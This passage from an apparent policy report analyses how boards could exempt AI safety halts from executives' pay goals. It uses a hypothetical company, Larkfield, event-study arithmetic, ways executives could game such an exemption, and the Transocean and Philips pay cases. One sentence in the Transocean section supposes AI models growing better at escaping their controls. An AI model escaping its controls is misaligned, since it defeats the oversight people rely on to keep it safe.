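That figure assumes that a three-month pause delayed the model by exactly three months. The delay could have been shorter if engineers used the time to fix other parts of the model, or if the launch was going to wait for a new data center anyway. It could have been longer if Larkfield lost its place in the queue for computing capacity. To estimate the actual delay, the committee would need the project schedule from before the pause and a record of what else ran late.

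Some customers may also leave before the delayed model arrives. If a rival releases a better model at the start of month 32, customers who bring Larkfield $0.2 billion a month might sign two-year contracts with the rival. Larkfield would then lose $1 billion from them by the end of month 36 and another $3.8 billion over the rest of the contracts. The committee can count these losses as a cost of the pause only if it believes the customers would have stayed had Larkfield's model been on time.

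The whole loss from a pause can fall after the award period in which the pause took place. If Larkfield pauses training in month 34 and the model was due in month 40, the pause does not reduce the current award, so that award needs no adjustment. The pause may greatly reduce the next award, so an exemption should apply to whichever award includes the loss. But if the board sets the next goal after the pause, it may lower that goal to allow for the late model, and an add-back would then compensate the executives twice. The board can avoid this by recording the launch date it assumed when it set each goal.

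### The effect on the company's market value

For a market-value goal, the committee has to estimate how much of a fall in the share price came from the halt. The standard method is an event study, which compares the actual change in a company's share price around an announcement with the change that would normally have occurred. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, sets out the usual steps. The analyst first uses an earlier period, such as the 120 trading days before the event, to estimate how the shares normally move with the market:

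expected return = α + β × market return

The constant α is the expected return if the market does not move, and β is how strongly the shares respond when it does. The analyst leaves the days around the event out of this first step because they would distort the estimate of normal movements. The analyst then subtracts the expected return on those days from the actual return to get the abnormal return.

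Before the halt, Larkfield is worth $900 billion. When it announces the halt, its shares fall 12% over two days while the market falls 4%. Larkfield's α is close to zero and its β is 1.25, so the market's movement predicts a fall of 5%. The abnormal fall is 7%, or $63 billion.

Larkfield's executives have a second award, which requires an average market value of $1,000 billion at the end of the period. The actual average is $945 billion. Adding back $63 billion brings it to $1,008 billion, which meets the goal.

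This calculation assumes that the whole $63 billion was still missing when the committee measured the average. If half had returned when the model went back on sale, the right add-back would be $31.5 billion and Larkfield would miss the goal. Adding back the full $63 billion in that case would be the same mistake as adding back sales that the company has already recovered. An event study of the announcement can't detect a recovery months later, when many other things have also affected the share price.

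The award also has to state whether the committee adds back dollars or a percentage. The fall left Larkfield worth $792 billion instead of the expected $855 billion. Adding back that $63 billion difference gives a later average of $1,008 billion without the halt, but if Larkfield's value would have stayed higher by the same percentage, the average would have been about $1,020 billion.

### How large the error can be

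Market-wide movements explain only part of the daily changes in a share's price. Suppose the unexplained changes in Larkfield's share price have a standard deviation, a measure of their typical size, of 2.5% a day. In MacKinlay's method, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) grows in proportion to the number of days, so the standard deviation over two days is 2.5% × √2, or about 3.5%. The conventional 95% margin of error is nearly twice that, so the abnormal fall could plausibly be anything from 0.1% to 13.9%, or from less than $1 billion to about $125 billion.

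The goal is met only if the committee adds back at least $55 billion, which corresponds to an abnormal fall of 6.1%. The estimated fall of 7% is less than one percentage point above that threshold, and its margin of error is almost seven points. With no other evidence, the chance that the true loss was large enough is only about 60%.

Researchers usually reduce such errors by averaging many events. MacKinlay illustrates this with 600 earnings announcements by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones Industrial Average. For the 238 he classed as bad news, the average abnormal fall on the day of the announcement was 0.68%, with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. For a single announcement, the standard error would be roughly 15 times as large, or 1.5 points, more than twice the average fall. He warns that tests based on one event are "not likely to be useful", and a compensation committee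 usually has only one halt to study.

Courts have the same difficulty in securities fraud cases, where experts often study a single company. *Power and Statistical Significance in Securities Fraud Litigation* argues that these studies typically have low statistical power, meaning a small chance of detecting a real effect, even when the fraud is large. Brav and Heaton, in *Event Studies in Securities Litigation*, add that when power is low and other news also affects the price, experts overestimate, on average, the losses they do detect.

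A committee would create this bias if it added back only statistically significant losses. Suppose the halt reduced Larkfield's value by 3%, or $27 billion. At the usual 95% standard, the committee would add back nothing unless the estimated fall was at least 6.9%. The estimate would be that large only about 13% of the time, and the add-back would then be more than twice the true loss. In nearly all other cases, the executives would get no adjustment for a real loss. Adding back the best estimate, whether or not it is significant, removes the bias but not the random error.

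Studying a longer period widens the margin of error, because each extra day adds price movement unrelated to the halt. Over ten days, the margin for Larkfield would be about 15 percentage points. Ekkayokkaya and colleagues (2023), in *Event study methods in corporate governance studies*, advise keeping the period as short as possible and starting from the day investors first learn the news. That day can be hard to identify for a halt. If a newspaper reports the safety problem on Monday and Larkfield announces the halt on Thursday, the price may barely move on Thursday even though the halt is costly.

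A newly listed company may have too little price history for this calculation. Anthropic's shares, for example, began trading on November 19, 2026, and will not have 120 days of prices until May 2027. An analyst can instead assume that the company's shares normally move exactly in line with the market, but MacKinlay recommends this only when necessary because it may bias the result. For Larkfield, this assumption would lower the expected fall from 5% to 4% and raise the add-back from $63 billion to $72 billion.

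### Separating the halt from the danger

Even a perfect estimate of the abnormal fall would not show the committee how much of it the halt caused, because announcing a safety halt gives investors two pieces of bad news. They learn that the company will lose sales while the product is unavailable, and that the product is dangerous, which may mean lawsuits, stricter regulation and fewer customers after the halt ends.

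If four of the seven percentage points reflect the danger, only three points, or $27 billion, come from the halt. Larkfield's adjusted value is then $972 billion, which misses the goal.

The right figure depends on what Larkfield would have done if it had not halted. If it had disclosed the danger and kept selling, investors would have lowered their valuation anyway, so the halt cost $27 billion. If it had kept selling and told nobody, the share price might have held up for a while, and the halt cost $63 billion. Allen and colleagues construct the "but for" case by replacing the defendant's unlawful conduct with proper conduct. A committee following this principle would add back $27 billion, because executives should not earn shares based on a price that investors would have paid only if the company had hidden a danger from them.

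If the board adds back only the smaller figure, however, an executive who is the first to discover the danger still loses shares by revealing it. A board that worries most about concealment might prefer to add back the full $63 billion, but that would also protect executives from investors' judgment of the product they built.

An event study can't reliably divide the seven points, whichever figure the board wants. *The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation* notes that the method can show that a price change was highly unusual but has limited ability to separate the effects of pieces of news released together. Some of the effects may cancel out. For example, investors might take the halt as evidence of good management, which would hide part of its cost. Larkfield could make the measurement easier by disclosing the danger and the halt on different days, but a company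 with a dangerous product should not delay either disclosure for that reason.

Comparisons with similar companies may not establish the size of the loss either. On December 4, Nvidia's shares had fallen 7.9% by late morning, according to NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?*. Investors were reacting to OpenAI's revenue shortfall, but the article also linked Nvidia's fall to testimony by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a likely delay to its quarterly report. AMD fell by 7.9% and Broadcom by 7.3%, which suggests that Nvidia's own news made little difference. But Qualcomm fell by only 1.8%, so a comparison with Qualcomm would leave about six percentage points of Nvidia's fall unexplained.

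Errors this large make a market-value add-back a poor way to decide whether an executive earns a large block of shares. A board could reasonably leave market-value goals unadjusted, as Tesla's clause for outside events does. That choice matters more when an executive must meet both a market-value goal and another kind of goal to earn shares, as in Elon Musk's 2025 award. Even an accurate revenue add-back would not restore any shares under such an award if the company still missed its market-value goal.

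### Extending the period

If the committee extends the deadline by the length of the halt, it needs only the dates of the halt and doesn't have to estimate lost sales. For example, if Larkfield halts for three months, its executives get 39 months instead of 36 to reach $120 billion.

Extending the period is simpler than estimating the loss, but less accurate. If Larkfield has sales of $4 billion a month after the original period ends, the extension adds $12 billion and brings the result to $123 billion. The payout is 125%, the same as if the committee had wrongly added back all the deferred sales. The extension replaces all three lost months, even though Larkfield has already recovered $5 billion of those months' sales. An extension of one and three-quarter months would add the correct $7 billion, but the committee would have to estimate the loss first to choose that length.

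An extension can also pay executives too little. If customers leave permanently and monthly sales after the period are only $2 billion, three more months bring total sales to $117 billion and the payout to 87.5%, slightly less than under the net add-back.

Training pauses produce the largest errors. In the example where Larkfield pauses training in month 34, the pause doesn't reduce the current award. Suppose the company is heading for $111 billion because of weak demand alone. An automatic three-month extension would double the payout from 62.5% to 125%, but would do nothing for the next award, where the loss actually falls. A clock extension should therefore apply only if the halt reduced results within the period. The committee still has to decide whether it did, though it doesn't have to estimate by how much.

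For a market-value goal, an extension is more attractive because the alternative is so unreliable. Larkfield's executives would have three more months to raise the average from $945 billion to $1,000 billion, an increase of 5.8%. They would get credit for a recovery after the halt only if the price did recover. However, a general rise in the market could also help them meet the goal.

### Comparing the company with its rivals

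The board could instead base the award on Larkfield's rank among five competing AI companies, measured by the percentage change in market value from the day before the halt to the end of the period. Suppose Larkfield gains 5%, from $900 billion to $945 billion, and the other four gain 15%, 10%, 6% and 3%. Larkfield ranks fourth. With $63 billion added back, its gain would be 12% and it would rank second.

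A relative measure therefore doesn't protect a company that halts alone, and it can make the penalty worse. If Larkfield's customers move to rivals, its results fall while its rivals' results rise. If Larkfield loses $7 billion in revenue and $4 billion of that goes to one rival, the revenue gap between them widens by $11 billion.

If all five companies halt, however, the committee doesn't have to estimate anything, because the comparison already accounts for the halt. Suppose each of the other four also loses seven percentage points, so their gains become 8%, 3%, −1% and −4%. Larkfield's 5% now puts it second, where it would have been if nobody had halted.

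An industry-wide halt changes the revenue calculation too, because customers have fewer alternatives and more of them wait. Suppose Larkfield now recovers $9 billion of its $12 billion in deferred sales within the period. Its net revenue loss is only $3 billion, and its reported revenue is $115 billion.

| Method | Larkfield halts alone | All five companies halt |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | $111 billion, 62.5% payout | $115 billion, 79.2% payout |
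| Net add-back | $118 billion, 91.7% payout | $118 billion, 91.7% payout |
| Three-month clock extension | $123 billion, 125% payout | $127 billion, 158.3% payout |
| Rank by change in market value | Fourth, instead of second | Second, as without any halt |

The net add-back gives the same payout in both cases if the committee estimates the loss correctly. But the loss is harder to estimate when every company halts, because no unaffected rival remains for comparison. The clock extension overpays even more than before, because it again doesn't account for the recovered sales.

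Event studies also mismeasure the loss from an industry-wide halt, because the halt moves the market index they use as a benchmark. On September 14, the first trading day after Dario Amodei and other AI leaders called for slower development, the Nasdaq 100 index fell 1.2% in early trading and the Philadelphia chip index fell 5.1%, according to The Korea Times' *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026). If Larkfield's β were 1.25 against either index, an analyst would have expected its shares to fall 1.5% using the Nasdaq 100 and 6.4% using the chip index.

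An actual industry-wide halt could move the benchmark further. If the index fell 8%, the model would predict a 10% fall for Larkfield. Larkfield's actual fall of 12% would then count as an abnormal fall of only 2%, or $18 billion. The adjusted value of $963 billion would miss the goal because the study would have treated most of the halt's effect as ordinary market movement. A broad index with few AI companies would reduce this problem, but it would also filter out less of the effect of unrelated AI news.

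The relative measure also has a weakness, because few listed companies resemble a pure AI developer. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, has no public share price, and the largest listed developers earn much of their money elsewhere. When AI-linked stocks fell on November 25 over the cost of infrastructure, Anthropic dropped 5.6% while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft fell 1.4% to 4.3%, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. An industry-wide halt could also hit Anthropic's shares harder, which would lower its executives' ranking even though every company had stopped at the same time.

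## How executives could game the exemption

An exemption pays executives for results that the company would have had without a halt. They can therefore profit by making a halt look more necessary, longer or costlier than it was. They may also take more risks beforehand, because halts no longer reduce their pay. Most of these abuses don't require an outright lie, since a real hazard, a debatable estimate and a sympathetic compensation committee can be enough.

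The examples of abuse use an invented AI company, Larkfield. Its award pays nothing if revenue is below $108 billion, 50% of the target number of shares at $108 billion, 100% at $120 billion and 200% at $132 billion. Unless an example gives a different figure, Larkfield's revenue without a halt would have been $118 billion, which pays 91.7% of the target.

### Presenting another delay as a safety halt

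Suppose Larkfield's next model performs badly in tests, and engineers need three months to retrain it. During that time they discover that the model will help users write malware, and they fix that in two weeks. The three-month delay costs $3 billion in sales, so Larkfield ends the period with $115 billion and a payout of 79.2%. If executives call the whole delay a safety halt, the committee adds back $3 billion and the payout rises to 91.7%. The hazard was real, but fixing it didn't reduce sales, because the retraining would have delayed the model by three months anyway.

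To reject this claim, the certifier would have to compare the project schedule with the date on which staff first recorded the hazard.

Accountants have studied a similar practice called classification shifting, in which managers move ordinary expenses into a category for one-off items. As McVay (2006) points out, this doesn't change the company's total earnings, so it works only on people who look at earnings without the one-off items. A compensation committee that adds back the cost of halts looks at results in much the same way.

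### Halting when a goal is out of reach

If the committee always estimated losses correctly, an executive could not use a halt to get paid for a goal the company was going to miss anyway. Suppose Larkfield is heading for $107 billion in revenue and a halt costs it $2 billion. The add-back raises reported revenue from $105 billion to $107 billion, which is still too little for any payout.

In practice, however, estimates contain errors, and an executive just below the minimum has nothing to lose from them. In the table, the committee is assumed to be equally likely to add back $2 billion too much or too little.

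| Revenue Larkfield is heading for | Payout without a halt | Average payout with a halt |
|---|---|---|
| $107 billion | 0% | 27.1% |
| $109 billion | 54.2% | 31.3% |
| $114 billion | 75% | 75% |
| $120 billion | 100% | 104.2% |

Although the committee's errors cancel out on average, an executive who was going to earn nothing can now expect about a quarter of her target shares. At $109 billion, the same uncertainty hurts her because an error can push the result below the minimum. Executives are therefore most tempted to call a needless halt when the company is about to narrowly miss the minimum.

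If the company keeps a list of known weaknesses in its systems, an executive could pick one that justifies a brief halt and choose when to halt, without having to invent a hazard. The temptation is greatest for an executive with few existing holdings in the company.

### Prolonging a halt or inflating a forecast

An accurate add-back gives executives no reason to prolong a halt, because the payout is the same however long the halt lasts. A clock extension is easier to exploit. In the earlier example, Larkfield halted for three months, deferred $4 billion of sales each month and later recovered $5 billion in total. If each month's deferred sales accounted for a third of that recovery, each month of the halt reduced revenue by about $2.3 billion, while each month added to the period brought in $4 billion. The payout would then be 111.1% for a two-month halt and 125% for a three-month halt.

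If engineers finish the repair after two months, executives have a reason to order another month of tests. That order would be hard to criticize, because nobody can prove that an AI system is perfectly safe.

Executives can also increase an add-back by inflating the sales forecast that the committee uses as its baseline. If they raise the forecast for the three halted months from $12 billion to $15 billion, the payout rises from 91.7% to 108.3%.

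An inflated forecast has drawbacks for executives. The board may use it to set a higher goal for the next award, and investors who hear it will be disappointed when the company falls short. Executives are most likely to accept those drawbacks when they already know about a hazard and expect to halt soon.

A baseline can be too high even if everyone is honest. For example, a committee that treated OpenAI's missed revenue goal for late 2026 as a forecast might add back sales the company was never going to make.

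### Taking more risks beforehand

An exemption can also weaken executives' reasons to prevent halts. Suppose Larkfield could add two weeks of safety tests before each release. The tests would cost $0.5 billion in sales over the period and cut the chance of a $7 billion halt from 30% to 10%. This would avoid an expected loss of $1.4 billion, so the tests are worthwhile for the company. The table shows how many percentage points of payout executives would lose on average from the tests and halts combined.

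| | Without extra tests | With extra tests |
|---|---|---|
| No exemption | 8.8 points | 5.0 points |
| Full exemption | None | 2.1 points |

Executives are better off running the tests if there is no exemption. A full exemption reverses this, because the tests still reduce sales but halts no longer reduce their pay. Their existing holdings still give them some reason to prevent a halt that would lower the share price.

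Executives could gain even more by rushing. Suppose they skip some tests and release a model four months early, which adds $4 billion in sales. A flaw that the tests would have caught then forces a halt that costs $3 billion, and Larkfield reports $119 billion. If the committee adds back the $3 billion, the adjusted result is $122 billion and the payout is 116.7%, compared with 91.7% if the executives had run all the tests and released the model on schedule. Their pay would reflect the extra sales from the early release but not the loss from the flaw they missed.

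### Evidence that pay adjustments favor executives

Some of these abuses succeed only if a committee accepts a weak claim. Research on ordinary pay adjustments gives some idea of how often that might happen. According to *Is Cash Compensation for Long-Tenured CEOs Efficiently Allocated?*, Gaver and Gaver reported in 1998 that one-off gains tended to raise chief executives' cash pay, while committees often shielded the executives from one-off losses.

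*Determinants of the Relations between Transitory Earnings and CEO Cash Compensation* (2007) found that this imbalance was larger at companies whose chief executive also chaired the board, and smaller in regulated industries, where outsiders watch companies more closely. *Is Cash Compensation for Long-Tenured CEOs Efficiently Allocated?* found the opposite pattern for asset sales among long-tenured chief executives. The imbalance has also weakened over the past two decades, as executives have benefited less from one-off gains and lost more from one-off charges.

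Economists explain the imbalance in two ways. Under the efficient-contracting explanation, boards exclude some losses so that executives won't avoid decisions that hurt this year's results but help the company, such as closing a failing plant. The case for exempting safety halts relies on the same reasoning. Under the managerial-power explanation, chief executives influence the directors who set their pay, and adjustments help those directors pay them more without provoking shareholders.

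*Why Do Large Positive Non-GAAP Earnings Adjustments Predict Abnormally High CEO Pay?* (Guest, Kothari and Pozen, 2023) found evidence for the managerial-power explanation at some S&P 500 companies. It compared earnings under standard accounting rules with the adjusted earnings that many companies announce, which leave out items that managers consider temporary. Where adjusted earnings were much higher, the chief executive received pay that other factors did not explain. This excess was 5% to 20% of total pay, or roughly $600,000 to $2.4 million. An earlier version of the study, covering 2010 to 2015, estimated it at $2.7 million, or 23%, according to Financial Executives International.

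The companies with large adjustments had lower earnings and share returns than others, but were more likely to beat the earnings targets in their pay plans. Guest and colleagues found that these companies faced less dissent from shareholders.

Guest and colleagues argue that honest adjustments at some companies help disguise self-serving ones at others. Several genuine safety halts across the industry could likewise make a dubious one look respectable. The excess pay was largest where the chief executive had relatively little influence, perhaps because a powerful one doesn't need an excuse for high pay. A board therefore can't assume that adjustments are harmless just because its chief executive has little influence.

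These results don't show that most adjustments are abusive. Companies with small adjustments did not appear to overpay, and Guest and colleagues believe most chief executive pay rewards skill and performance. They could not tell whether directors knowingly took part or were fooled.

Bloomfield, Gipper and colleagues (2020) found good support for the efficient-contracting explanation in *Cost Shielding in Executive Bonus Plans*. They studied 8,000 annual plans for chief executives' cash bonuses at 1,442 US companies from 2006 to 2017. They scored each performance measure by how many costs it ignored, from 0 for net earnings to 3 for sales, and averaged the scores in each plan. Boards chose measures that ignored more costs at companies with more growth opportunities and more investment in intangible assets, such as research, where executives might otherwise cut spending that pays off later.

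Boards also shielded new chief executives from the costs of their predecessors' decisions, then gradually withdrew the protection. To check whether changes in strategy explained this pattern, Bloomfield and colleagues looked at chief executives who left unexpectedly because of illness or death. Boards increased the shielding after those departures too.

Bloomfield and colleagues warn that permanent shielding can undermine discipline, because managers may come to believe they will never answer for their own investments. The same warning applies to safety halts. A new chief executive may inherit a dangerous system, but after five years in the job she is responsible for most of what the company has built.

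The study covers only measures that boards chose at the start, usually in the first three months of the financial year. It cites other research on changes made after the results were known. That research concludes that committees use such changes to exclude bad events outside executives' control, but also frequently to increase bonuses opportunistically.

This research gives boards another reason to fix the terms of an exemption when they grant the award, though none of it is about safety halts and much of it is about cash bonuses rather than shares.

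### Transocean's safety bonuses for 2010

A board worried that executives will neglect prevention might add a safety goal to the award. The offshore drilling company Transocean had such a goal in 2010, when an explosion on its Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people, including nine of its employees, and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. In its pay report, the company still called 2010 "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". SEC staff challenged the claim, and Transocean (2011) replied that August.

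Safety accounted for a quarter of Transocean executives' target cash bonuses, according to Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths* (2011). They received about two-thirds of the safety part, according to Doig's short news summary, *Transocean Execs Land Fat Safety Bonuses* (2011). Transocean's *Form 10-K/A* (2011) shows that the company paid cash bonuses at 44.8% of target across all its goals. If Doig's summary is right, safety supplied about 17 of those 44.8 percentage points.

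The sums were modest. Chief executive Steve Newman's whole bonus was $374,062, about 6% of a pay package worth $5.8 million.

Transocean measured safety by its total recordable incident rate and its total potential severity rate, and both had fallen across the fleet. An incident rate can fall in a year with a catastrophe because ordinary accidents are much more common. In 2009, Transocean had 0.77 recordable incidents per 200,000 hours of work. At that rate, a fleet that worked 40 million hours in a year would have 154 incidents. An explosion that killed nine employees would add nine, so ten fewer minor injuries elsewhere would outweigh it. *Bonuses come first at Transocean* (Barr, 2011) says the company's statistics ignored the 11 deaths, but the incident rate would have had this weakness even if it had included them.

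The compensation committee had already seen that the incident rate could mislead. The 2009 rate was the company's best ever, yet four employees died in accidents on its rigs that year. SEC staff noted that the committee had chosen not to award bonuses for 2008 and 2009 because of deaths, and asked why it had paid them for 2010. They also asked how the Deepwater Horizon's severity rate compared with those of about 120 other rigs.

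Transocean amended its pay report in November 2011, but its senior executives had responded to public criticism sooner. Five days after the company filed the original report, they said they would donate their safety bonuses to the victims' families, according to Dittrick in *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses*.

An AI company could repeat Transocean's mistake by rewarding a fall in minor incidents, such as harmful answers to users, while its models became better at escaping their controls. Rewarding a low number of halts would be worse, because it would bring back the penalty that the exemption removes.

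### Which safeguards would work

A board can add several safeguards to an exemption, but each has gaps, and each can discourage a justified halt.

| Safeguard | Abuse it limits | Abuse it leaves | When it could deter a justified halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of gains and losses | Rushed releases | Relabeled delays | If the committee subtracts gains only after a halt |
| Cap on the add-back | Greatly inflated forecasts | Small overestimates near the minimum goal | If the halt is very costly |
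| Limit on duration | Prolonged halts | Short, needless halts | If the repair takes longer than the limit |
| No exemption late in the period | Last-minute halts to rescue a goal | Earlier abuses | If a hazard appears late |
| Deferred payment | Claims that later evidence disproves | Neglected prevention | If the executive expects to lose her job |
| Recovery of shares | Deliberately false claims | Honest overestimates | If she fears a wrong finding of dishonesty |
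| Publication of the reasons | Claims that outsiders can check | Claims that depend on secret evidence | If publication would expose a flaw or invite lawsuits |

In the example of the rushed release, subtracting the $4 billion in early sales brings the payout back to 91.7%. The committee must subtract those sales whether or not the company halts. If it subtracts them only after a halt, an executive who finds the flaw earns 116.7% by continuing and 91.7% by stopping. The committee therefore needs to know about skipped tests even when nothing goes wrong, but executives have little reason to record them.

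With a $6 billion limit on the add-back, the inflated forecast would produce a payout of 87.5% instead of 108.3%. The limit wouldn't stop an executive heading for $107 billion, who needs to overestimate by only $1 billion. It would also leave executives with nothing after a halt costing $20 billion, because Larkfield would report $98 billion and the committee could raise that only to $104 billion. Capping the adjusted payout at 100% of the target works better, because executives would still receive 91.7% after the same halt.

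The committee should also use a sales forecast that staff prepared before anyone recorded the hazard, and reduce it if past forecasts were too high. If Larkfield's forecasts had averaged 25% above actual sales, the committee would reduce a $15 billion forecast to $12 billion.

**Limits on duration.** A two-month limit on the exemption removes the reward for an unnecessary third month of tests. But if the repair needs three months, executives start to lose shares while the system is still dangerous, which gives them a reason to restart it early. A renewable limit avoids most of this problem. The exemption could last 30 days at first, long enough for several of the 2026 halts, and continue only if the certifier approved new evidence each month.

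**Late halts.** Banning exemptions near the end of the period removes protection when executives may need it most. Suppose a hazard appears four months before the end, when Larkfield is on track for $109 billion. A halt that lowered the result by $2 billion, to $107 billion, would cost the executives their whole payout of 54.2%.

Errors near the minimum matter so much because the payout jumps at $108 billion, so the board could instead remove the jump. If the payout rose in a straight line from zero at $96 billion to 100% at $120 billion, random errors would no longer change the average payout at $107 billion or $109 billion. NRC staff had a similar objection to sharp thresholds in utilities' targets. The disadvantage is that executives would earn 45.8% of their target shares at $107 billion, where the original scale pays nothing.

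**Deferred payment and recovery.** Larkfield could immediately release the shares earned on its reported results and hold the restored shares for two years, so that evidence of a false claim has time to emerge. An executive who leaves during that period should keep her restored shares unless her claim was dishonest, because otherwise the board could strip her of them by dismissing her for halting.

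Taking back the restored shares isn't enough to deter a lie, because an executive who is caught ends up no worse off than if she had been honest. The award needs an additional penalty. If G is the value of the restored shares, q is the chance that the committee discovers the lie and P is the additional penalty, a lie doesn't pay as long as:

q × P ≥ (1 − q) × G

In the earlier example of a $4 billion halt, the adjustment restored shares worth $3.8 million. If the chance of discovery is 25%, the additional penalty must be at least $11.4 million.

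An honest executive would risk the same penalty if the committee wrongly decided she had lied. If she thought there was a 25% chance of that, the exemption would be worth nothing to her on average. The committee should therefore take shares back only if it has proof of dishonesty, such as altered test results or a backdated record, and not just because the danger turned out not to be real.

**Neglected prevention.** None of the safeguards in the table gives executives much reason to pay for better tests, but restoring only part of the lost payout would. In the extra-tests example, executives gain by running the tests as long as the exemption restores no more than about 64% of what a halt costs them. At that level, the $7 billion halt would still cost them 10.4 percentage points of payout, compared with 29.2 points without an exemption. The less the board restores, the more reason executives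 have to prevent halts, but the more they lose by ordering one.

**Publication.** Outside attention can discourage some abuses. *SEC Scrutiny and the Evolution of Non-GAAP Reporting* (2008) found that SEC intervention led some companies to stop reporting adjusted earnings that they had used opportunistically. But a long explanation can leave shareholders confused. Brookings' *Decoding CEO Pay* describes a large company's 2015 pay report that filled 15 single-spaced pages, yet shareholders would have struggled to understand the adjusted earnings measure that determined 40% of the chief executive's cash bonus.

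A few specific facts would be more useful: the payout before and after the adjustment, the forecast the committee used, and the date staff first recorded the hazard. The company should also list any special awards from the same year, since a board could use one to replace shares denied under the exemption rules. In 2010, for instance, Transocean's committee gave some senior executives one-time awards that did not depend on performance, citing concerns that they might leave.

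Publishing the full record immediately could help attackers exploit an unfixed flaw. The company could instead give the record to the certifier at once and publish it after the repair, but before the restored shares vest. Customers could still sue, because the record might show that the company had sold them a dangerous system.

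## What investors object to, and the alternatives they prefer

Shareholders can object to an exemption even if its safeguards are good. Their vote on executive pay usually doesn't bind the board, but few directors want to lose it. Shareholders are likely to resist most when a committee raises executives' pay after they have lost money, as happened at Philips, a Dutch maker of medical equipment. Some large investors would rather pay executives in shares that vest slowly and have no performance goals, which would make an exemption unnecessary.

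### Why shareholders might vote against an exemption

A fund that owns 10 million shares loses $50 million if a halt lowers the price from $100 to $95, and no committee reimburses it. The fund may resent an executive who receives all her performance shares as if the halt had never happened. But the lower price also reduces the value of her shares. In the earlier example of a $4 billion halt, her award would have been worth $10 million without the halt and was worth $9.5 million after the halt and the adjustment, so she lost the same 5% as the fund. Without the adjustment, she would have lost 43%.

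The complaint is much stronger against an exemption for cash bonuses, because a restored cash payment doesn't fall with the share price. A board that wants shareholders' support should therefore limit the exemption to pay awarded in shares.

Investors may also suspect that the executives caused the hazard. A fault exclusion is meant to deal with this, but investors have to trust directors to enforce it against executives they work with. A finding from an outside evaluator would be more convincing.

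Investors also have to trust the committee's judgment. Even if the board decides in advance how to estimate the loss, the committee must judge which sales the company lost and which it only delayed. An outside accountant could check the estimate.

The research on pay committees suggests that adjustments also tend to favor executives. A board can write terms that work in both directions, so that executives lose credit for sales gained from a rival's halt. Investors will find those terms easier to believe once the committee has lowered an executive's pay under them.

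Finally, investors may complain that pay no longer follows results, since they can't collect dividends from revenue the company never received. An accurate add-back keeps pay partly tied to results. In the Larkfield example, executives received 91.7% of their target shares because the company would have missed its goal even without the halt.

That reply is weaker if halts are routine. If Larkfield halts in most award periods, its board could assume $3 billion of lost sales when it sets the goal and add back only losses above that amount. Executives would then gain by preventing small halts, but also by skipping one that the company needed.

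### How Philips adjusted pay for 2021

In June 2021 Philips began a voluntary recall that, according to MedTech Dive, eventually covered about 5.5 million sleep apnea machines and other respirators. Dutch News' *Philips shareholders vote overwhelmingly to reject bonus for CEO* (2022) put the cost at nearly €900 million. A voluntary recall is a fairly close equivalent of an AI company's voluntary safety halt.

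According to Philips' *Report of the Remuneration Committee 2021*, the pay committee counted the recall's full effect against both the executives' cash bonuses and the earnings goal in their long-term share awards. It did make an allowance for a shortage of electronic components that kept Philips from delivering orders.

Philips estimated from its confirmed orders that the shortage had delayed €498 million of sales. The committee added back half of that when it calculated bonuses, and 75% of the lost profit when it calculated the long-term award. It said the percentage was higher for the long-term award because that award measured earnings only in the last of its three years, so a bad 2021 affected it disproportionately.

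| | Sales growth (bonus) | Earnings per share (long-term award) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for any payout | 0% | €1.31 |
| Result without the shortage allowance | −1.2% | €1.16 |
| Result the committee used | 0.3% | €1.43 |
| Payout for that goal | 57.5% of target | 76% of target |

Neither goal would have paid out without the allowance. If the committee had added back 50% of the lost profit instead of 75%, earnings per share would have dropped to about €1.34 and the payout for that goal to about 49%.

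The other half of the long-term award depended on shareholder return. Philips ranked 16th of 20 companies on that measure, too low for any of that half to vest, so 38% of the target shares vested overall.

Chief executive Frans van Houten received a cash bonus of €850,915, or 64% of target. Only about €400,000 of it came from his individual goals. The rest depended on adjustments, because reported free cash flow was also below the minimum until the committee adjusted it for the shortage and other items. Dutch News gave his total bonus as €1.8 million, which appears to include the long-term shares.

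The committee argued that the shortage was outside Philips' control and that demand was strong, with a record order book. It applied the same adjustments across the company and wanted to keep staff from leaving. It also noted that van Houten's total pay, measured at the share price when the performance period ended, was less than half what it had been in 2020.

Some adjustments went against the executives. The committee left out the large gain Philips had made by selling its household appliance business. With that gain included, earnings per share were €3.63, more than twice the €1.71 needed for the maximum payout. The committee also allowed for the delayed orders when it set the 2022 goals, so executives would not get credit for the same sales twice.

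The committee therefore took several of the precautions that an exemption for AI safety halts would need. However, it chose the percentages after the year had ended, when it could see which ones would lift the results above the minimum. There is no evidence that it chose them for that reason, but shareholders could not rule this out.

### Anger at the adjustment and anger at the recall

Shareholders cast 79.38% of votes against the pay report at Philips' annual meeting on May 10, 2022 (Philips, 2022). The recall probably contributed. Dutch News reported that several large shareholders had said they would vote against the bonus because of delivery problems and the faulty breathing machines. Philips' share price had more than halved in a year, and Van Houten told the meeting that he owned many shares himself and felt "the pain like everyone else".

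But shareholders had a more direct way to protest against the recall at the same meeting. Shareholders of Dutch companies vote each year on whether to discharge the management board, which means releasing its members from liability for their conduct during the previous year. At Philips, 93.45% voted in favor. They also re-elected Paul Stoffels, the chairman of the pay committee, with 90.66% of the vote.

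Shareholders cast about 610 million votes on each question, including abstentions. They cast 483 million against the pay report and 558 million for discharge, so holders of at least 430 million votes must have done both. Most of the shareholders who rejected the pay report were therefore not trying to punish management in every way they could.

Stoffels later discussed the result with 13 large shareholders, who held about 45% of the shares. According to Philips' *Annual Report 2022*, most of them accepted that the board should sometimes be able to adjust pay. They objected to adjustments for top executives in a year that had been bad for shareholders, but understood why the company had made them for other staff. This is Philips' own summary, but the company had little reason to exaggerate criticism of its adjustments.

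The two votes had the opposite results in 2023. Philips' market value had fallen from about $32 billion to less than $14 billion during 2022, according to Fierce Biotech's *Philips shareholders vote against freeing execs from legal liability over 2022's troubles*. MedTech Dive reported that the current executives gave up €425,951 in bonuses and shares for 2022, while van Houten, who had stepped down as chief executive that October, kept a bonus of €208,370. Philips (2023) cited the "negative experience of the company's shareholders" when it announced the waivers.

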